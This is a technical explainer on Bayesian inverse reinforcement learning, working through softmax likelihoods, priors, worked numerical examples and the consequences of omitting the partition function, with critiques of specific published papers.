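# Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning: inferring a reward from demonstrations, and the problem of normalisation

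## What does Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assume, and how does it turn actions into beliefs about a reward?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns each state of the world a number for how desirable it is, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, the behaviour is given, usually as a record of a person or a program at work, and the reward function is unknown. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning produces a probability distribution over reward functions. It starts from a prior, the learner's beliefs before it has seen any behaviour, and ends with a posterior, its beliefs afterwards. Most papers call the observed agent the expert, but "demonstrator" is safer because much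 of the subject concerns how expert the agent really is.

The method is useful in practice because people can do many things whose reward they could not write down. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give walking and driving as examples, and add that demonstrations are easy to collect, since a car manufacturer can learn from its own customers. A reward function can also be reused when the situation changes. If a road closes, a learner can use the driver's reward to plan a new route, which it could not do if it had only memorised the driver's turns.

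Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning also matters to alignment researchers. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method called QVIRL, presents it as one way to apply three principles for beneficial AI that the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in 2019. As the paper restates them, the system's only objective is to realise human preferences, the system is at first uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The prior expresses the initial uncertainty, and the demonstrations supply the behaviour. The first principle fits less closely, because a posterior only describes a reward, and some further procedure has to act on it.

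### A decision problem small enough to solve by hand

The standard setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities T(s,a,s′) of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Adding a reward function R defines a solvable problem, which is to choose actions that maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards.

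Imagine a corridor with four places in a row: the Café, the Hall, the Passage and the Library. In the Hall and the Passage, a person can step left, towards the Café, or right, towards the Library, and a step always succeeds. The visit ends when the person reaches the Café or the Library. Let γ be 0.9, and suppose for now that the person cares only about coffee, so R(Café) = 1 and every other place has reward 0.

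The optimal Q-value Q*(s,a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. In symbols,

Q*(s,a) = R(s) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′) V*(s′), with V*(s) = the largest Q*(s,a) over the actions a,

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In a state that ends the visit, V* is simply the reward of that state. From the Hall, one step left reaches the café, so Q*(Hall, left) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. From the Passage the best plan is two steps left, worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, while a step right ends the visit with nothing, so Q*(Passage, left) = 0.81 and Q*(Passage, right) = 0.

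The remaining value is Q*(Hall, right) = 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. This is only 0.171 below the value of going left, even though a coffee drinker who steps right from the Hall has gone the wrong way. Q* assumes optimal behaviour after the step, so the coffee drinker turns round at once and loses only time. A single step in the wrong direction is therefore weak evidence about what someone wants if the step is easy to undo.

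### The inverse problem and its many answers

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, introduced the inverse problem to machine learning, though control theorists had studied essentially the same question since the 1960s. He defined the task as determining the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the environment.

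Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then characterised every reward function that makes a given policy optimal, a policy being a rule that assigns an action to each state. Relabel the actions so that the policy takes a₁ everywhere, write P(a) for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and list the rewards of all states in a vector R. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* sets out, the policy is optimal exactly when every other action a satisfies

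(P(a₁) − P(a)) (I − γP(a₁))⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the value of each state under the policy. The condition therefore requires that, from every state, the average value of the next state is at least as high after taking a₁ as after taking a.

Too many rewards satisfy the condition. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies it for every policy. In the corridor, someone who always walks right could value the library at 1 and the café at 0, or the library at 100 and the café at 50. Any positive value for the library works, as long as the café is worth less than nine tenths of it. Ng and Russell used two rules of thumb to choose among such rewards. They preferred a reward that puts a wide gap between the best action and the next best, and one with small values in most states. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that Russell had recognised this ambiguity in 1998, and that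 it remains even when the learner has perfect information about optimal behaviour.

A tie-breaking rule picks one reward and discards the others. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued against this with an example of four states, s₀ to s₃. The demonstrator's action in s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4 and to s₂ or s₃ with probability 0.3 each. Every other action is deterministic, and the demonstrator's policy keeps returning to s₁. The demonstrator may return because s₁ has a high reward, but may equally be trying to reach s₂, or s₃, and return to s₁ for another chance. Reporting only one of these three explanations would hide the uncertainty, so Ramachandran and Amir proposed reporting a probability for each.

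### From a prior to a posterior

Ramachandran and Amir's model assumes that the learner knows everything about the environment except the reward. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, also assume that the transition probabilities and discount factor are known, but note that a learner could instead place priors on both. Because the learner computes Q* from the true transition probabilities, it also assumes that a human demonstrator knows them. If a visitor walked to the library because they wrongly believed it sold coffee, the learner would treat the walk as evidence that they wanted to read.

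The prior P(R) assigns a probability to each reward function before any observation. In the formal model, the demonstrator's reward is a draw from this distribution.

The learner then needs a rule that connects a reward to behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is trying to maximise total reward and is not, for instance, taking random actions in order to explore. The larger Q*(s,a) is, the more probable action a should be in state s. They turn this into the softmax, or Boltzmann, rule:

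P(a | s, R) = exp(βQ*(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s,b)),

where the sum runs over all the actions b open to the demonstrator in state s. As a function of R, this probability is the likelihood of the observed action. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one, and it is the simplest instance of the partition function. Ramachandran and Amir abbreviated it to Z, a shorthand that conceals its dependence on the reward, and Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis later picked out the resulting formula as probably the weakest point of the approach. Later papers, among them *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), print the sum in full.

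The argument so far does not require the exponential. Many other functions rise with Q*, and Ramachandran and Amir defend theirs on the grounds that it satisfies their assumptions and is "easy to reason with". *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) lists other models that fit the same Bayesian frame, including a demonstrator who is rational except for occasional lapses, and models of systematic irrationality. Each changes only the likelihood. The softmax has the practical advantage of giving every action some probability, so a single mistake by the demonstrator makes the true reward less probable but doesn't rule it out.

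The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better actions. At β = 0 all actions are equally likely, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is the exponential of β times the difference in their Q-values, so with β = 2, an action whose Q-value is higher by 1 is about 7.4 times as likely. β is also written as α, c or η. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) divides by a parameter λ instead of multiplying by β, so a small λ means a consistent demonstrator.

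The basic model treats β as known. Ramachandran and Amir say in a footnote that the probabilities should be conditional on β, but they treat it as a fixed parameter for simplicity. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis give it a gamma prior, a distribution over positive numbers, and infer it along with the reward. Fixing β in advance remains common when there are several demonstrators of unequal skill. For example, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) analyses a baseline that sets each demonstrator's β from a declared level of suboptimality before fitting.

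One more assumption extends the rule from single actions to a whole record. The demonstrator follows a stationary policy, meaning that the chance of choosing an action in a state does not change with time or with what happened earlier. Ramachandran and Amir have in mind an agent that learned its policy beforehand and now only carries it out. A demonstrator who is still learning, or who tires, breaks the assumption. If it holds, the observed choices are independent once the reward is fixed, and the likelihood of the data D = (s₁,a₁), …, (sₖ,aₖ) is a product:

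P(D | R) = P(a₁ | s₁, R) × … × P(aₖ | sₖ, R).

Bayes' theorem then gives the posterior:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

The evidence P(D) is the average probability of the data over all rewards, weighted by the prior. It is the same for every reward, so it cancels when the learner compares two rewards.

The product above leaves out the probability of starting in s₁ and of each later state transition, which are also part of the full probability of a record. These factors do not depend on the reward, so they cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem, as Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis prove. The learner still needs the transition probabilities to compute Q*.

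### Choosing the prior

Ramachandran and Amir proposed four priors in 2007, each suited to different background knowledge, and in all four the rewards of different states are independent.

- A uniform prior, for a learner with no information, gives equal weight to every value between −Rmax and Rmax. If the learner does not want to name a limit, it can use a constant density over all real numbers.
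- A Gaussian prior, with density proportional to exp(−r²/2σ²), suits problems in which most states have negligible reward.
- A Laplacian prior, with density proportional to exp(−|r|/2σ), serves the same purpose. It has a sharper peak at zero and allows the occasional large value more readily.
- A Beta prior, with density proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) for x = r/Rmax, is for planning problems with a few goal states. It piles its weight at both ends of the range, so a state is probably worth either very little or a great deal.

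Ramachandran and Amir also prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and the learner knows all of it, the earlier algorithm of Ng and Russell returns the single most probable reward under the Laplacian prior. That algorithm's preference for small rewards, which had looked like a rule of thumb, amounts to an unstated Laplacian prior, because a penalty on the sum of the absolute rewards is, up to a constant, the logarithm of a Laplacian density.

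It is often wrong to assume that the rewards of different states are independent. In an adventure game, whether a door is locked ceases to matter once the player has the treasure, so neighbouring states tend to have related rewards. For such games, Ramachandran and Amir used the Ising model from physics, which ties each state's reward to those of its neighbours. In their tests, it recovered the reward with less error than the uniform and Gaussian priors. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) introduced a Dirichlet prior, under which the rewards of all states are non-negative and sum to one. Fixing the total separates the size of the reward from the softmax parameter, which are otherwise hard to distinguish. Simpler priors have remained in use. Ho and colleagues used a uniform prior in 2016, and *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel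 Gibbs Sampling* (2026) builds on a Gaussian prior over the weights of a linear reward.

A uniform prior over rewards can still favour some behaviours over others. Suppose the values of the café and the library are each uniform between 0 and 1. An optimal demonstrator in the Hall goes right only if the café is worth less than nine tenths of the library, which has probability 0.45. Before seeing anyone move, the learner therefore expects a left turn with probability 0.55, because the café is nearer.

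### One update, with every number

The learner watches someone in the corridor step right from the Hall to the Passage, then right again into the library. We consider only three candidate rewards to keep the arithmetic short. "Café only" gives 1 to the café and 0 to the library, "library only" gives 0 to the café and 1 to the library, and "both" gives 1 to each. Each candidate has a prior probability of one third, β is 2 and γ is 0.9.

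| Quantity | Café only | Library only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Q*(Hall, left) | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |
| Q*(Hall, right) | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| exp(βQ*) in the Hall, left + right | 6.050 + 4.297 = 10.347 | 1.000 + 5.053 = 6.053 | 6.050 + 5.053 = 11.103 |
| Probability of right in the Hall | 0.415 | 0.835 | 0.455 |
| Q*(Passage, left) | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.810 |
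| Q*(Passage, right) | 0.000 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| exp(βQ*) in the Passage, left + right | 5.053 + 1.000 = 6.053 | 4.297 + 6.050 = 10.347 | 5.053 + 6.050 = 11.103 |
| Probability of right in the Passage | 0.165 | 0.585 | 0.545 |
| Likelihood of both steps | 0.0686 | 0.4881 | 0.2480 |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.0229 | 0.1627 | 0.0827 |
| Posterior | 0.085 | 0.607 | 0.308 |

Each probability of going right is the second term of the sum above it, divided by the total. Under "café only" in the Hall, for example, it is 4.297 / 10.347 = 0.415. The three entries for prior times likelihood add up to 0.2682, the evidence. Dividing each entry by the evidence gives the posterior.

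The second step is stronger evidence against "café only" than the first. After the first step alone, the posterior would be 0.244 for "café only", 0.490 for "library only" and 0.267 for "both". The step out of the Hall counts only mildly against the café, since a coffee drinker could still have turned round. The step out of the Passage is final, and it cuts the probability of "café only" to about a third of what it was. "Both" remains plausible after the two steps, because a person who likes the two places equally has only a slight reason to prefer the nearer one.

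The same two steps can lead to different beliefs, depending on the learner's prior and the β it assumes. If the learner had expected a coffee drinker, with a prior probability of 0.6 for "café only" and 0.2 for each of the other two rewards, the posterior probabilities would be 0.219 for "café only", 0.518 for "library only" and 0.263 for "both". If it had kept the equal prior but assumed β = 10, which describes a much more careful demonstrator, "library only" would reach 0.805, "both" would fall to 0.195, and "café only" would have a probability below one in ten thousand.

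The learner may also have to act on the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir show that the policy with the smallest expected loss is optimal for the posterior mean of the reward. In the corridor, the mean is 0.393 for the café (0.085 + 0.308) and 0.915 for the library. Going left from the Hall is then worth 0.9 × 0.393 = 0.354 and going right 0.81 × 0.915 = 0.741, so the learner always heads for the library. It thus avoids the mistakes of a demonstrator who wanted only the library, who would turn left from the Hall 16.5% of the time at β = 2. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis found the same effect in simulations with randomly generated decision problems and mazes, averaged over 100 runs. Policies from their main sampling method outperformed the demonstrator by the demonstrator's own reward, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. Those demonstrators followed a softmax policy, as the learner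 assumed.

### Three versions of the softmax

Papers that speak of a "Boltzmann-rational" or "maximum entropy" demonstrator do not all use the same formula. The rule above applies the softmax to single actions and values each by Q*. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to whole trajectories, that is, to complete sequences of states and actions from start to finish. In an environment without chance, and with β set to 1,

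P(τ | θ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z(θ),

where R(τ) is the total reward along trajectory τ, θ stands for the parameters of the reward, and Z(θ) is the sum of exp(R(τ′)) over every trajectory τ′ that the demonstrator could have followed.

Ziebart and colleagues derive the exponential form by describing each trajectory by features, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns, and requiring the model to match the demonstrator's average feature counts. Many distributions meet this requirement, so they choose the one with the highest entropy, which adds no preference between trajectories beyond what the match requires. That distribution is exponential. The derivation justifies the softmax as a cautious summary of the data, but it does not show that people choose this way. Their method looks for the single θ that makes the data most probable, but the same formula can serve as the likelihood in Bayes'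 theorem, and Bajgar, Abate and colleagues list it among the models that a Bayesian learner may adopt.

Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two rules with a small road map. Three routes from A to B have equal reward, and two of them share their first stretch before forking. The rule over whole trajectories gives each route probability 1/3 because their rewards are equal. The rule based on Q* gives probability 1/2 to each of the two actions at A, the separate route and the shared stretch, because their best continuations are worth the same. The fork then splits the shared stretch's half equally, so each overlapping route gets 1/4. The separate route is more probable only because it has fewer branches, and the probabilities change for the trip back from B to A. Worse, under the Q* rule the trajectory with the highest reward need not be the most probable one.

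Ziebart and colleagues compared the two rules on GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with 7,403 trips held back for testing. The trajectory version predicted at least 90% of the distance correctly on 53.0% of trips, against 50.4% for the Q* version. Its average log probability was −6.85, against −7.91, so a typical route was almost three times as probable under the trajectory version. The gain in route prediction was modest, but the gain in the probabilities, which a Bayesian learner uses, was larger. However, they modelled the road network as deterministic, which favours the trajectory version.

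The trajectory version fails when actions have uncertain outcomes. Multiplying exp(R(τ)) by the probability of the transitions along τ doesn't fix this, because Gleave and Toyer show that the resulting model describes a demonstrator who seeks risk. Their example, simplified from Ziebart's thesis, is a choice between a long safe path and a shortcut that may end badly. If the safe path has a total reward of 2, and the shortcut yields 4 or −10 with equal probability, the shortcut's average reward is −3. The safe path has weight exp(2) = 7.39, the lucky shortcut has weight 0.5 × exp(4) = 27.30, and the unlucky shortcut has almost none. The modelled demonstrator therefore takes the shortcut 79% of the time, as if they could choose its outcome. A learner that used this formula would have to infer an odd reward to explain a cautious person's behaviour.

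Maximum causal entropy, the third version, avoids this. It counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's own choices and leaves out the randomness of the environment. "Causal" refers to timing: as *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) explains, each action may depend on past states and on nothing that happens later. The resulting rule is again a softmax over single actions, but it replaces Q* with entropy-regularised, or "soft", values:

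Q_soft(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ × the expected V_soft(s′),

V_soft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ_soft(s,b)).

The reward may now depend on the action as well as the state, and the sum again runs over the actions b available in s. The only change from the equations for Q* is that this logarithm of a sum replaces the maximum. Q* is the value of an action if the demonstrator makes no further mistakes, while Q_soft is its value if the demonstrator keeps choosing by softmax, plus a bonus for keeping options open. In the risky example, the shortcut has value −3 and the safe path 2, so with β = 1 the demonstrator takes the shortcut with probability 1/(1 + exp(5)), or about 0.7%.

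On the road map, by contrast, the soft values agree with the trajectory version. If every route has a reward of 1 and β and γ equal 1, the fork has soft value log(2 × exp(1)) = 1.693. Its exponential is twice exp(1), the weight of the third route, so the driver at A takes the shared stretch with probability 2/3 and each of its two branches with probability 1/3. Gleave and Toyer prove that the two versions coincide whenever the environment is deterministic and the starting state is fixed. In that case, the exponential of the starting state's soft value is the partition function over all trajectories, so one backward pass through the states can compute it.

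| Version | Value in the exponent | What the denominator sums over |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by Q* | Reward of the action, followed by the best possible continuation | The actions open in the current state |
| Whole trajectories | Total reward along the trajectory | Every feasible trajectory from the start |
| Actions by soft values | Reward of the action, followed by a softmax continuation and its entropy bonus | The actions open in the current state, each with a value that already contains such sums for later states |

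The label a paper uses doesn't reliably show which row it belongs in. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* calls its demonstrator Boltzmann-rational and writes the likelihood as a product over actions, as in the corridor, but it computes the Q-values by soft value iteration. The QVIRL paper also uses the Boltzmann label, but with optimal Q-values.

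## What does the partition function do, and what goes wrong when it is left out?

All three versions of the softmax divide one exponential by a sum of exponentials. The numerator, exp(βR), grows with how good the demonstrator's act would be if R were the true reward. A reward explains a choice when it makes that choice good compared with the alternatives, and dividing by the sum, Z(θ), makes this comparison. Without this division, a reward that makes everything valuable would score highly whatever the demonstrator did.

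*Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (Hoegerman and Losey, 2023) describes Z(θ) as calibrating the model of the human, because one trajectory's reward means little until the learner can compare it with the rewards of other trajectories. Calibration in this sense sets the scale of the likelihood, but it does not guarantee a calibrated posterior, whose 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time.

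### One choice and two rewards

Suppose the demonstrator picks X over Y, β is 1, and the learner considers two rewards equally probable beforehand. Reward A assigns 1 to X and 0 to Y, while reward B assigns 2 to X and 3 to Y. The demonstrator therefore chose the better option if A is true and the worse option if B is true.

| Quantity | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| exp(value of X) | 2.718 | 7.389 |
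| exp(value of Y) | 1.000 | 20.086 |
| Z, the sum of the two | 3.718 | 27.475 |
| Likelihood of choosing X | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Posterior with Z | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Posterior without Z | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Posterior with Z after three choices of X | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Posterior without Z after three choices of X | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Without Z, the learner assigns more probability to the reward under which the demonstrator made a mistake, and that probability rises each time the choice is repeated. A choice of Y would also favour B, because it would score 1 under A and 20.086 under B. The probability of B would rise to 0.95 after a single such choice. Since B gives both options a higher value than A does, no sequence of choices can lead this learner to A.

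After K independent choices, leaving out Z has the same effect as using the correct likelihood with a prior proportional to P(θ) × Z(θ)^K. Here Z is 7.39 times as large under B as under A, so after three choices the learner reasons as if it had started out favouring B by about 403 to 1. This distortion grows with every observation, whereas the influence of an ordinary bad prior fades as data accumulate.

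Without Z, the result also depends on the zero point of the reward scale. Adding 3 to both values under A makes X worth 4 and Y worth 3, which describes the same preference. With Z, the posterior for A stays at 0.73. Without Z, A becomes the more probable reward, but at 0.88. Fixing the zero point by hand, for example by setting Y to 0 under both rewards, doesn't solve the problem. X is then worth 1 under A and −1 under B, and the learner without Z favours the right reward, but with a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.73.

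Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their method treats the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot as evidence about what the engineer wants. They show that adding the same constant vector to the features of every trajectory does not change the posterior, because it multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator by the same factor. The same holds for inverse reinforcement learning from trajectories. Without the denominator, the factor does not cancel. A robot learning how to carry a cup would then infer a stronger preference for height if its engineer measured height from the floor instead of the table.

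Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, so the log-likelihood of a choice is β times its value minus log Z(θ). That gives 1 − 1.313 = −0.313 for A and 2 − 3.313 = −1.313 for B. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues, 2020) uses an identity that explains the subtracted term. In a deterministic environment with β = 1, log Z(θ) is the highest score any policy can reach under θ, where a policy's score is its expected reward plus its entropy. The log-likelihood therefore measures how far the demonstrator's reward fell short of that maximum.

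Eysenbach and colleagues needed this subtraction to reuse a robot's past experience by identifying which of several tasks each recorded trajectory would have suited. Their illustration has two trajectories and two tasks, and one task has larger rewards. If each trajectory is assigned to the task under which it earned the most, both go to the task with the larger rewards. After subtracting log Z, each task receives one trajectory.

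### What cancels and what does not

Papers often call both Z and the evidence P(D) a normalising constant, but the two behave differently when the learner compares two rewards. For K independent demonstrations, the ratio of the two posteriors is

P(θ₁ | D) / P(θ₂ | D) = [P(θ₁) / P(θ₂)] × exp(β(R₁ − R₂)) × [Z(θ₂) / Z(θ₁)]^K,

where R₁ and R₂ are the total values of the demonstrations under θ₁ and θ₂. The evidence and the transition probabilities have cancelled, as before. The last factor remains, because each reward has its own Z.

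The transition probabilities cancel only where they appear outside the sum. If a learner applies the trajectory version to a stochastic environment, the transition probabilities also appear inside Z(θ), where they weight each possible trajectory.

Z is easy to drop by accident. The usual sampling algorithms compare two rewards at a time, so they need only the ratio of the posteriors and never have to compute P(D). Bajgar, Abate and colleagues drop P(D) and the transition probabilities for this reason, but they keep the sum over actions. Z is also constant in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the reward is fixed and only the policy varies. Eysenbach and colleagues point out that earlier algorithms ignored Z because it does not depend on the policy. Z does depend on the reward, however, and the reward varies in the inverse problem.

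The corridor from the previous section shows both a harmful and a harmless omission. Without denominators, the visitor's two steps to the right score exp(2 × 0.729) = 4.30 under "café only" and exp(2 × 1.71) = 30.57 under each of the other two rewards. The posterior would then be 0.066 for "café only" and 0.467 each for "library only" and "both", whereas the correct figures were 0.085, 0.607 and 0.308. The walk to the library is worth the same under "library only" and "both", but the two rewards differ in what the visitor gave up by not going to the café, which the numerator leaves out. After ten identical walks, a learner with denominators would favour "library only" over "both" by about 870 to 1, while a learner without them would still consider the two equally probable.

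The comparison between "café only" and "library only" is correct even without the denominators. The two rewards are mirror images of each other, so the denominators for the Hall and the Passage swap. Their product is 62.6 under both rewards, so it cancels.

### The missing denominator of 2007

The paper that introduced Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning loses the denominator between one formula and the next. Ramachandran and Amir write the probability of a single observation as exp(αQ*(sᵢ,aᵢ,R)) / Zᵢ, where α is their symbol for β. They write the probability of the whole record O as exp(αE(O,R)) / Z, where E is the sum of the observed Q-values and Z is "the appropriate normalizing constant". So far nothing is missing. Their equation 3 then gives the posterior as

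P(R | O) = (1/Z′) exp(αE(O,R)) P(R).

For this to be correct, Z′ must contain Z as well as the evidence. Ramachandran and Amir say that Z′ is hard to compute, but that this is not a problem because their samplers need only the ratio of the densities at two points. This holds for the evidence but not for Z, which changes with R. They omit Z explicitly in the proof of their Theorem 4, on how quickly the sampler converges, where they drop the uniform prior and the normalising constant and continue with αE(O,R) alone.

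If the prior is uniform between −Rmax and Rmax for every state, the printed posterior, taken literally, peaks where every state has the reward Rmax, whatever actions the demonstrator took. Raising a state's reward can never lower an optimal Q-value, because the agent could keep its old plan and collect at least as much as before. E is therefore largest when every state has the reward Rmax. Each Q-value then equals Rmax/(1 − γ), the upper limit that Ramachandran and Amir use in the same proof.

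A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, makes every policy optimal, as Choi and Kim note in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), so checking for optimality does not exclude it. The softmax with its denominator penalises it. If each state has four actions, a constant reward gives every observed action a probability of 1/4, the same as choosing actions uniformly at random. Any reward that predicts the demonstrations better than chance has a higher likelihood.

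Theorem 4 still holds after the correction. It restricts the rewards to a small range, which also keeps the logarithm of each denominator in a small range, so the same proof works with larger constants.

The paper does not say what the code for its experiments did. Its pseudocode takes the distribution to sample as an input but doesn't show how to compute it, and the text says only that the experiments sampled equation 3 with a uniform prior. Ramachandran and Amir report smaller errors than Ng and Russell's earlier algorithm, and sampled rewards close to the true distribution in a problem with 16 states. These results would be surprising if the posterior had strongly favoured Rmax everywhere. However, the bias would have been slight if α was small, so the results don't establish what the code did.

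Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis restate the 2007 posterior as printed, with no denominator except the evidence, and the sampling rule they derive from it compares only the exponentials. In their exploratory experiments with the original method, the starting point mattered most, and the method improved on the initial reward only slightly, though consistently. A missing denominator could explain this, but so could a sampler that explores slowly. In their own softmax model, they divide by the sum over actions.

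Later papers mostly include the denominator without comment. Choi and Kim write it as a sum over actions and attribute the resulting likelihood to Ramachandran and Amir. Brown and Niekum do the same in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and explain that the formula favours rewards for which the demonstrator's actions have higher Q-values than the alternatives. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024) and the QVIRL paper (2026) also include the denominator. Anyone implementing the method from the 2007 paper alone should therefore use its formula for the likelihood of a single observation and write out Zᵢ as a sum over actions.

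### A flat prior without limits

Restoring the denominator does not rescue Ramachandran and Amir's unbounded alternative to the uniform prior, the constant density over all real numbers.

Consider a task that never ends, and add a constant c to the reward of every state. Every Q-value rises by c/(1 − γ), so the numerator and each term of the denominator grow by the same factor, and the likelihood stays the same. The QVIRL paper mentions this invariance as a reason to model how uncertainty about different Q-values is correlated. For a flat prior it is fatal. The likelihood is constant along a line of rewards that is infinitely long in both directions, and the prior gives every stretch of the line equal weight. The total weight is infinite, so nothing can scale it to one. Statisticians call such a posterior improper. It does not assign probabilities to rewards, and a sampler would drift along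 the line for ever. (In a task that can end early, such as a visit to the corridor, adding a constant does matter, because it changes how much the visitor gains by staying.)

Fixing one of the values removes this problem, but with a flat prior the posterior can still be improper. Suppose Y is worth 0, the value x of X has a flat prior, and β is 1. If the demonstrator picks X once, the likelihood 1/(1 + exp(−x)) rises towards 1 as x increases, and the area under it is infinite. If the demonstrator then picks Y once, the likelihood becomes exp(x)/(1 + exp(x))², and the area under it is 1. The posterior is now proper because no value of x makes both choices nearly certain. This suggests that, with a flat prior, a demonstrator who never makes a mistake can be harder to learn from than one who sometimes does. Speckman, Lee and Sun (2009), in *Existence of the MLE and Propriety of Posteriors*,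 give necessary and sufficient conditions for a proper posterior in a wide class of choice models that includes the softmax.

Any proper prior avoids both problems if the learner keeps Z, because the likelihood then never exceeds 1. If the learner drops Z, even a proper prior may not be enough. One example is the Laplacian prior with no upper limit on the rewards. When every state has the same reward c, the numerator grows as exp(βkc/(1 − γ)) for k observations, while the prior density for N states shrinks as exp(−Nc/2σ). With 16 states, γ = 0.9 and β = σ = 1, the exponents are 10kc and −8c, so a single observation makes the posterior improper.

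### When Z can be ignored

Hoegerman and Losey show in Proposition 1 that a learner can ignore Z when it does not depend on θ, because Z is then a common factor in the numerator and denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. If Z differs between two rewards that the prior allows, dropping it changes the ratio of their posteriors.

Hoegerman and Losey illustrate the usual case with a robot arm that learns how to hold a cup. The person shows one angle s, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and the robot considers two rewards: −5(s + 1), which favours holding the cup horizontally, and −(π/2 − s), which favours holding it vertically. The "vertical" reward is higher at every angle, since it is never below −1.57 and the "horizontal" reward is never above −5. Suppose the person holds the cup exactly horizontal, with β = 1 and equal priors. Integrating to find Z for each reward gives "horizontal"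 a posterior probability of 0.95, compared with 0.03 if Z is left out. They report that as β increases, a robot that ignores Z always learns to hold the cup vertically, even when the person wants it horizontal.

Their Proposition 2 is meant to give the exact condition under which Z is constant. It assumes a linear reward, R(ξ,θ) = θ·Φ(ξ), where Φ(ξ) lists the feature totals of trajectory ξ and the weight vector θ has length one. According to the proposition, Z is the same for every θ if and only if the feature totals of the possible trajectories form a sphere centred at zero. They argue in the proof that two weight vectors have equal Z only if every reward that some trajectory earns under one is also earned by some trajectory under the other, and that only a sphere satisfies this.

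The "only if" is wrong. Suppose the feature totals fill a solid ball evenly. Turning θ has the same effect on Z as turning the ball, which leaves the ball unchanged, so Z is the same for every θ. The ball also meets the matching condition in the proof, since the rewards run from −σ to σ in every direction, where σ is the radius. A Gaussian cloud centred at zero would also work.

The "if" also needs an extra condition, because Z sums over trajectories and several trajectories can share the same feature totals. If the totals form a circle but most trajectories have totals near its northernmost point, Z is larger for a θ that points north than for one that points south.

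Z is constant if the distribution of feature totals over trajectories is rotationally symmetric about zero. When the features are bounded, this symmetry is also necessary for Z to be constant at every β, because Z, as a function of the vector βθ, is the distribution's moment-generating function and determines the distribution completely. At a single value of β, Z could be constant by coincidence.

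This correction admits more cases than Hoegerman and Losey allowed, but few of them are realistic. As they point out, the average of each feature must be zero. Distance travelled and time taken are never negative, so they average zero only if they are zero for every trajectory. With two or more features, a finite set of trajectories cannot be rotationally symmetric unless all the feature totals are zero. The weight vector θ must also have a fixed length. If its length can vary, Z grows with it even when the features are perfectly symmetric, and a learner without Z will favour long weight vectors.

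### Which published methods leave it out?

Hoegerman and Losey name three earlier methods that, in their words, "may not explicitly account for the normalizing function". They later cite the same three as the source of the "ignore" approach, which did worst in their simulations. The equations in only one of those three papers support the claim.

In *Active Reward Learning from Critiques* (2018), Cui and Niekum have a robot show a trajectory to a person, who marks the good and bad parts. Their background section repeats the 2007 formula with Z absorbed into Z′, but their own likelihood keeps Zᵢ. It needs Zᵢ because the probability that an action is bad is 1 − exp(αQ)/Zᵢ, and a constant in front of the formula cannot absorb a term inside the subtraction. Their algorithm for choosing questions computes the sum over actions explicitly.

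*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the second of the three, prints the full softmax with its denominator.

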